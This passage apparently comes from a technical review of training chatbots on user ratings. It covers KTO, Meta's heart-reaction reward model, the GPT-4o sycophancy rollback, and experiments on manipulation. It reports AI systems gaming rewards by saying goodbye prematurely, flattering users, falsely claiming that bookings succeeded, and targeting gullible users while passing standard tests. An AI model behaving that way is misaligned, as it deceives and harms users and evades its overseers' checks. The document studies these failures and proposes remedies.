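Most rated replies have no correction and no rival to form a pair with. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced, can train on them directly. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. As in DPO, the implied reward is the change in a reply's probability since training began:

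r(x, y) = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

The loss depends on the user's rating:

L_KTO = λ_D [ 1 − σ( β( r(x, y) − z₀ ) ) ] for a liked reply,

L_KTO = λ_U [ 1 − σ( β( z₀ − r(x, y) ) ) ] for a disliked one.

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the current model and its starting version, which measures how much the model has drifted in general. A liked reply counts as a gain only if its probability has risen by more than that. The constant β controls how quickly further gains or losses stop mattering. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much liked ("desirable") and disliked ("undesirable") replies count.

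Suppose β is 1, z₀ is 0.2 and both weights are 1. If a reply has become twice as likely, its r is 0.69. The loss is 0.38 if the user liked the reply and 0.62 if they disliked it. Training therefore raises the probability of liked replies and lowers that of disliked ones. Calculating z₀ exactly would require many new replies, so the researchers estimate it by matching each prompt in a small batch with a reply to a different prompt. Omitting z₀ lowered scores on two reasoning tests by about four points each.

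The weights help when one rating is much more common than the other. If n_D and n_U are the numbers of liked and disliked replies, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

1 ≤ λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) ≤ 1.5.

The feedback that Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted from chats had about fifteen negative examples for every positive one. With λ_U = 1, the rule would set λ_D between 15 and 22.5. BlenderBot 3's likes and dislikes were nearly equal in number, so λ_D would be between about 1.1 and 1.6. A developer who cares most about avoiding harmful replies might give dislikes more weight than the rule does.

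In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the preferred replies from a dataset of pairs, and KTO still outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs. In another, they kept only one reply per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's replies to the reference replies 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO. Each figure had a margin of error of nearly four points, so KTO was at least competitive despite having less data.

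Ethayarajh and colleagues removed examples at random in these experiments, but users of a deployed chatbot choose which replies to rate, so the experiments do not test the effect of selective rating. The weights can correct an imbalance between likes and dislikes, but they cannot correct for some kinds of conversation being rated more often than others. The researchers call for tests on models in real use.

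KTO offers some protection against occasional mistakes. When a label strongly contradicts what the model has learned, the example has little effect on training, which is useful if the user pressed the wrong button. The same property can make KTO ignore a correct label that is hard to learn. If users give a reply conflicting ratings, KTO with equal weights favours the majority. But this does not protect the pasta recipe with cheese if five vegans rate it negatively and the 95 contented users don't rate it, because all the ratings are then negative.

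### Meta's reward model for heart reactions

Han and colleagues at Meta give the fullest recent account of reward-based training on public reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, though only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs-up because hearts were more strongly associated with users returning. New users whose share of messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Hearts may not cause people to return, since people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and come back.

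The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a million replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They chose the replies so that 10% had hearts. They treated the rest as negative examples, although most users who give no heart are probably not dissatisfied. The model therefore predicts how likely people are to give a heart rather than whether they found the reply good. Given one new reply with a heart and one without, it ranked the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

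To test whether these predictions were useful, Han and colleagues looked back at ten updates of Meta's chatbot, none of which had been trained directly to earn hearts. For each update, they calculated the average predicted score on the same 10,000 prompts and compared it with the change in the live rate of hearts. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten updates, the data would also fit a true correlation of about 0.8, which would still help a developer identify an update that users will like less. Han and colleagues recommend using the score, together with separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to decide whether to release a new version.

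They then used the model as a reward. So that hearts would not be the only goal, they combined it with two reward models trained on annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each reward had its own set of prompts. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The chatbot was a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Each training run took one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips.

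Meta tested the three versions on the public, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase, from about 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million replies, is too large to be chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats each prompt as independent although one person can send many.

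The gains came mainly from a change in personality. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their average length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so there is little reason to think it made the chatbot more accurate. The reward model also tended to penalise justified refusals. Filtering such cases out of its training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract this.

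The version with the highest weight on hearts also learned to say goodbye too often. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The chatbot therefore began to end conversations that users had not finished. When one user typed gibberish several times, the chatbot said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without that reward.

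This problem would be hard to find in the heart counts, because the worst version earned the most hearts. Han and colleagues found it by reading replies. Lowering the weight on hearts limited the behaviour but lost most of the gain. They suggest rewarding hearts in a future version only when the helpfulness score is already high. A goodbye would then earn a reward when the user was leaving, but not when the user had just said hello.

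### Developers' stated use of ratings

In an experiment, Meta trained chatbots on users' reactions and tested them publicly. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

In his account of the field as of 2026, Lambert writes that some applications use people's choices between two replies to train later models, while others use them only to compare existing ones. His example of the first use is image generators such as Midjourney, which offer several pictures and train on the one the user selects. He adds that outsiders don't know the balance between human and AI-generated preferences for the latest language models.

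Developers can also train on users' messages but have other people judge the replies. OpenAI told customers who tried early InstructGPT models on its test site that it might train on their data. It did train on their prompts, but its contractors wrote and ranked the replies. Users therefore can't tell from such a notice whether their ratings or complaints influence the model.

### Direct comparisons

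There is little evidence on whether corrected replies work better than RLHF. Shi and colleagues did not include RLHF with PPO among their baselines for JUICER, and the reward-based learning in FITS is not a substitute for it. JUICER's better score in conversation therefore doesn't show that it would beat a well-run RLHF system.

Jin and colleagues made a closer comparison, testing both DPO on rewrites that used the user's follow-up and online DPO with a reward model. In online DPO, the model generates 64 replies to a prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become a new preference pair. All versions started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives win rates for the first two tests and a score for the third.

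| Training | Overall quality for the particular user | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites using the follow-up | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| General reward model | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Reward model with the user's summary | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

Training on the rewrites worked best for particular users, while training with reward models worked far better on general tests. But we can't conclude from these results that the form of the feedback caused the difference. The reward-model versions trained on a selected set of high-quality prompts and kept generating new replies, while the rewrites were fixed in advance. Jin and colleagues attribute the gap on general tests partly to the prompts, because those tests use difficult single questions and the rewrites came from longer conversations.

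The rewrite method also relied on a reward model to filter out poor rewrites. Ten people compared the trained models' replies with those of the original Llama model. They preferred replies from the rewrite version 72.6% of the time and replies from the version using a reward model with user summaries 74.0% of the time. The difference is too small to show which method is better, and the human evaluation did not include the version with a general reward model.

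*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, reports that simple preferences contained most of the information needed to recover annotators' overall preference in a dataset with several kinds of annotation. Scores and written comments added little. But this test favours simple preferences, because the outcome it predicts is also a preference. It does not measure whether comments help a model write better replies, and the survey concludes that language is more useful for specific improvements.

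A fair experiment would train two copies of the same model on the same conversations and let each generate the same number of replies. One copy would learn from users' complaints and the other from paid comparisons of replies to the same messages. Because complaints cost less to collect, the experiment should also compare the two methods at equal total cost.

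## When pleasing the user is the wrong target

RLHF and training on corrected replies share a weakness when the feedback comes from users, because a user's approval is not the same as the quality of the reply. Users can like a reply that is false or be disappointed by one they needed to hear. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them.

| | Correct and beneficial reply | Wrong or harmful reply |
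|---|---|---|
| User is pleased | A pasta recipe that works | Praise for a business plan that will lose the user's savings |
| User is displeased | News that a warranty has expired; a refusal to help someone read an ex-partner's messages | A wrong answer about the Wars of the Roses that the user notices |

Feedback is a good guide when a working recipe pleases the user or a wrong answer annoys them. In the other three cases it favours the wrong reply, and JUICER would probably handle them as follows:

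| Case | Satisfaction classifier | Reply corrector |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot correctly says that the warranty has expired, and the user answers, "That can't be right" | Labels the reply as bad | Writes a reply that gives way to the objection, perhaps by saying that the warranty may still apply |
| The chatbot calls the business plan brilliant, and the user thanks it | Labels the reply as good, so the dialogue model learns to imitate it | Does nothing, because it rewrites only bad replies |
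| The chatbot refuses to help read the messages, and the user calls it useless | Labels the refusal as bad | Writes a more obliging reply, possibly with instructions |

Search results with the warranty terms could help the corrector repeat that the warranty has expired, but the classifier doesn't see those results when it chooses among the candidate replies. The praise for the business plan is harder to catch because the user has no reason to complain until they have lost the money. Complaints about justified refusals are a known problem, which Peng and colleagues had to correct in WildReward's data.

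### How strongly people prefer agreement

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Standing instructions told one version to put accuracy first while staying respectful and two others to be agreeable to different degrees. The fourth had no special instructions. The versions behaved differently in automated tests. The last column gives accuracy on factual questions when a simulated user kept arguing for another answer.

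| Instructions | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

About 400 people then used the four versions, half to discuss policy questions such as a four-day working week and half to get comments on emails they had written. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, and trusted it less than the version without instructions. The agreeable versions did not score significantly better than the version without instructions. Training on ratings like these would discourage frank disagreement but do little to encourage more flattery. Because the policy questions had no correct answers, participants may have been objecting to an assistant that argued with their opinions rather than to accuracy itself.

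In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker preference for validating replies. They note that agreeing with users is often right, because users are often right. They therefore had a language model judge both whether a user's claim was valid and how far each reply endorsed it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more validating reply than the less validating one. In many comparisons, neither reply was more validating.

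| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human preference data does not simply teach models to flatter. But in Chatbot Arena, the closest of the three to feedback from a deployed chatbot, the preference for validation was strongest where validation was wrong. The exact size of that preference is uncertain because the figure may rest on little more than a hundred comparisons, the minimum for inclusion in the table.

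Even a weak preference can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that stronger optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the replies with the highest rewards. Suppose that a model flatters users in 20% of its replies, and that people prefer the flattering reply in 55% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula turns that preference into a reward difference of

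log(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20.

With the exact RLHF solution from the previous section, the share of flattering replies rises to 23% if β is 1, to 65% if β is 0.1, and to 93% if β is 0.05. The raters' preference is the same in all three cases, but a smaller β means stronger optimisation for it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The company said it was concerned about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

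OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared that week, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), treats the thumbs ratings as one of several causes. Among other changes, the update altered memory, the freshness of the data and the use of feedback, and added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies.

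A small calculation with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose that an honest reply scores 1 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering reply scores 0 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply wins when

0.9w > (1 − w) + 0.5w,

which means when w is above about 0.71. If w starts at 0.60 and two changes each add 0.08, either change alone leaves the honest reply ahead. Both together raise w to 0.76, and the flattering reply wins.

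Neither account gives results for the update without the thumbs-based reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem that reward caused. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This also matters for methods like Jin and colleagues', which give the model a summary of the user's preferences.

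OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update had generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Such trials track thumbs ratings, choices between two replies and usage, so this one partly measured the approval that the new reward had encouraged. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

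Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or personality, block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, to try some models with volunteers first, and to change how it uses feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. It still described thumbs ratings as often useful and did not promise to stop using them. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a collection of outside reactions, former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe is more sceptical. He calls any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

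### Manipulation of simulated users

Flattery is a mild way to win approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on ratings could also produce lies and manipulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that already had safety training, and built four settings in which harmful behaviour could earn good ratings:

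| Setting | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| A user discusses a harmful habit, such as gambling, with a therapy chatbot | To encourage the habit |
| A user wants to book a trip or a table, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
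| A user asks about politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Language models played the users and rated the conversations from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot on them with KTO. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

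In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then had most users give good ratings to sound advice, while only a minority rewarded encouragement of their habits. The descriptions of that minority included traits such as gullibility or heavy dependence on the chatbot. Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice.

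The way examples were selected may help explain why 2% was enough. Only the top 6.25% of conversations counted as thumbs-up, so if the vulnerable users gave the highest ratings, they could supply up to 2 / 6.25 = 32% of the positive examples. A real service's ratings could be similarly lopsided if delighted users are much more likely to click.

The chatbot could learn which users were gullible without being told. In one version, with equal numbers of gullible and other users, their descriptions differed only in whether they liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned to target the users who liked red. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could only tell them apart as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

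Standard tests often failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on sycophancy and toxicity. These tests average over many ordinary prompts, but the harmful behaviour depended on signs that a particular user was vulnerable. Asking the model to write out its reasoning did not prevent the behaviour, and the model usually justified harmful advice as good for the user.

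The researchers tried two remedies. One was to mix examples from existing safety datasets into every round of training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up to 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A developer relying on those scores would have thought the model safer than it was.

The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped claiming false successes but learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter missed much of this, although it had access to the failed bookings and its instructions described hiding errors as deception. In the therapy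 setting, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

### Whether real users would produce the same result

The main objection to this experiment is that no real person rated anything. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and concede that some details are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took up a harmful activity always had a good experience at first. Language models may also be poor stand-ins for people. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that simulated users became highly sycophantic towards a chatbot as soon as they had something to respond to, while real users became only slightly more sycophantic. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found simulated users unusually polite. Asking them to use fewer polite phrases moved 11 of 18 test tasks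 to a different level of difficulty.

Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not how often it would. The 2% result is central to this defence because it requires only a few real users to reward harmful replies. They add that repeatedly releasing such models to real people would be expensive and, in these settings, ethically doubtful. They also cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators that wrong answers were right. They argue that evaluators should be harder to manipulate than users, because the model usually has no information about the individual evaluator.

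This is good evidence that the effect is possible, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be on a real service. Errors in the simulation could make it look larger or smaller than it is. Simulated users who praise too readily may be easier to manipulate than people, but if they praise everything, manipulating them does less to raise the chatbot's ratings.

Newer work has mostly extended the experiment rather than replicated it. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), the simulated users don't reward harmful behavior. They offer only general praise or harmless style preferences, and they accept refusals. The paper concludes that misalignment can develop even from this benign training. That would extend the concern beyond vulnerable users, but these users are also simulated, so the objection remains. Meta's test of heart reactions used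 real people, and its chatbot learned to say goodbye too often, which confirms that a model can exploit the public's ratings, though in a much less harmful way.

### How users rated disempowering conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic-led study of conversations with Claude published in January 2026, provides evidence about what real users reward. A language model flagged conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the chatbot. The researchers call this disempowerment "potential" because a conversation rarely shows whether any harm followed. The most common severe kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of 1.5 million ordinary conversations.

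The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than rated conversations overall. This was true for all three kinds of risk and in every subject area.

A smaller group of conversations contained signs that harm had actually occurred. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, while those who had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values gave ratings well below average. Some of the latter, for example, had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The low ratings are partly a result of the method, since expressions of regret were among the signs the researchers looked for. But the contrast is plausible, because people can report a harm only after they have recognised it.

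Users chose whether to give these ratings, so the earlier warning about selection bias applies. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Someone who shares a personal crisis may give a thumbs-up for sympathy and patience rather than for the risky advice. The study therefore shows that ratings don't reliably reveal these risks, but it doesn't show that users want to be misled.

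The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts and used the reward model to select among them. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. A reward model trained on broader criteria thus avoided the preference for such replies found in the raw ratings, but did little to reduce them.

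### Are corrections safer than ratings?

The JUICER experiments measured word overlap and crowdworkers' approval but not sycophancy, so this comparison rests mostly on how the methods work. As in the comparison with RLHF, the advantage of corrections is that developers can read a fixed training text before training. At one minute each, one person could check JUICER's roughly 10,500 corrections in about 175 hours.

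But the corrections themselves may be sycophantic, because the corrector starts from the assumption that the complaint is right. The classifier then adds a search for approval on a smaller scale. Suppose that one candidate in 20 is a flattering falsehood, and that the classifier scores such replies above all others. If the corrector's 60 candidates were independent, the chance that at least one of them is a flattering falsehood would be

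1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

A corrector that flatters only 5% of the time would then produce flattering training examples almost every time. Real candidates are similar to each other, which lowers that rate but doesn't remove the bias towards flattery.

Williams and colleagues partly tested this in early experiments with a simpler method, which imitated the best-rated conversations without penalising bad ones. The results were similar, although the model learned more slowly and less reliably. Imitation therefore doesn't prevent the problem when user approval determines which conversations the model imitates. Their method had the model produce new replies over many rounds, whereas JUICER uses only one. A harmful habit has less opportunity to grow in a single round, so most of JUICER's safety advantage probably comes from stopping early and from the chance to inspect the data. A service that retrained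 every week without reading its corrections would lose both of these safeguards.

### Remedies

The most direct way to protect a true but disappointing answer is to check the complaint before correcting anything. If a user disputes the warranty's end date, the system can look up the date. If the chatbot was right, the corrector could keep the fact and improve only the explanation or the tone. Language models seem able to at least sort justified from unjustified agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader for this that matched human judgements in about 92% of 398 examples. They suggest using such labels to rebalance preference data so that it contains enough cases in which the better reply corrects the user, but they did not train a model on rebalanced data. A fact check also can't settle questions of personal judgement, such as whether someone should leave their partner.

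Developers commonly combine approval with other rewards, but how they combine them matters. In a weighted sum, enough approval can make up for a false statement, as in the calculation above. A threshold like the one Han and colleagues suggest for hearts would prevent this if it covered accuracy and safety as well as helpfulness, but it would still depend on the tests used to measure them. OpenAI's main reward signal worked until other changes weakened it, and Williams's filter pushed the model towards manipulation that the filter couldn't recognise. The safety examples in Williams's experiment failed because they came from other conversations, so they did not directly oppose the reward for harmful replies to vulnerable users.

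A language model that acts as judge can also introduce sycophancy. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with automated judges. The instructions for some judges emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, while those for others played them down. The emphasis raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it.

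Delayed ratings would give users time to discover the consequences of a reply. OpenAI's plan to favour long-term satisfaction follows this idea, and *Position* (2026) likewise argues that training for short-term approval can conflict with users' long-term interests. In the Claude data, people who regretted sending a message gave low ratings, so asking a week later might catch more such cases. People who had adopted false beliefs were satisfied, and many would probably still be satisfied a week later. Fewer people would answer a later question, which would make selection bias worse. Return visits can't replace delayed ratings, because people who have become dependent on a chatbot also come back.

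A longer delay doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate, either. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods get better at optimizing for distant rewards. They tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to test this properly. *Who's in Charge?* recommends research on training for long-term outcomes but doesn't test such training.

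In the GPT-4o case, expert human testers noticed something that the automated evaluations and the user trial had missed. Their doubts had no effect because OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers, so reviewers need the authority to stop a release. They also need more than a random sample, because 1,000 random conversations would include only about 20 from a vulnerable 2% of users, and harmful replies might be hard to spot among the rest. Reviewers should read extra conversations about health, money and relationships, and compare how the chatbot answers the same question from people who seem more or less easily led.

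Developers can also change who gives the ratings. Community Alignment's annotators showed almost no preference for validating replies, and slightly preferred the less validating ones when a moral claim was invalid. They judged different conversations under different instructions, so their independence from the user may not explain these preferences. A developer could test this by having such annotators judge replies that users had already rated, then examining the replies that users approved of and the annotators did not.
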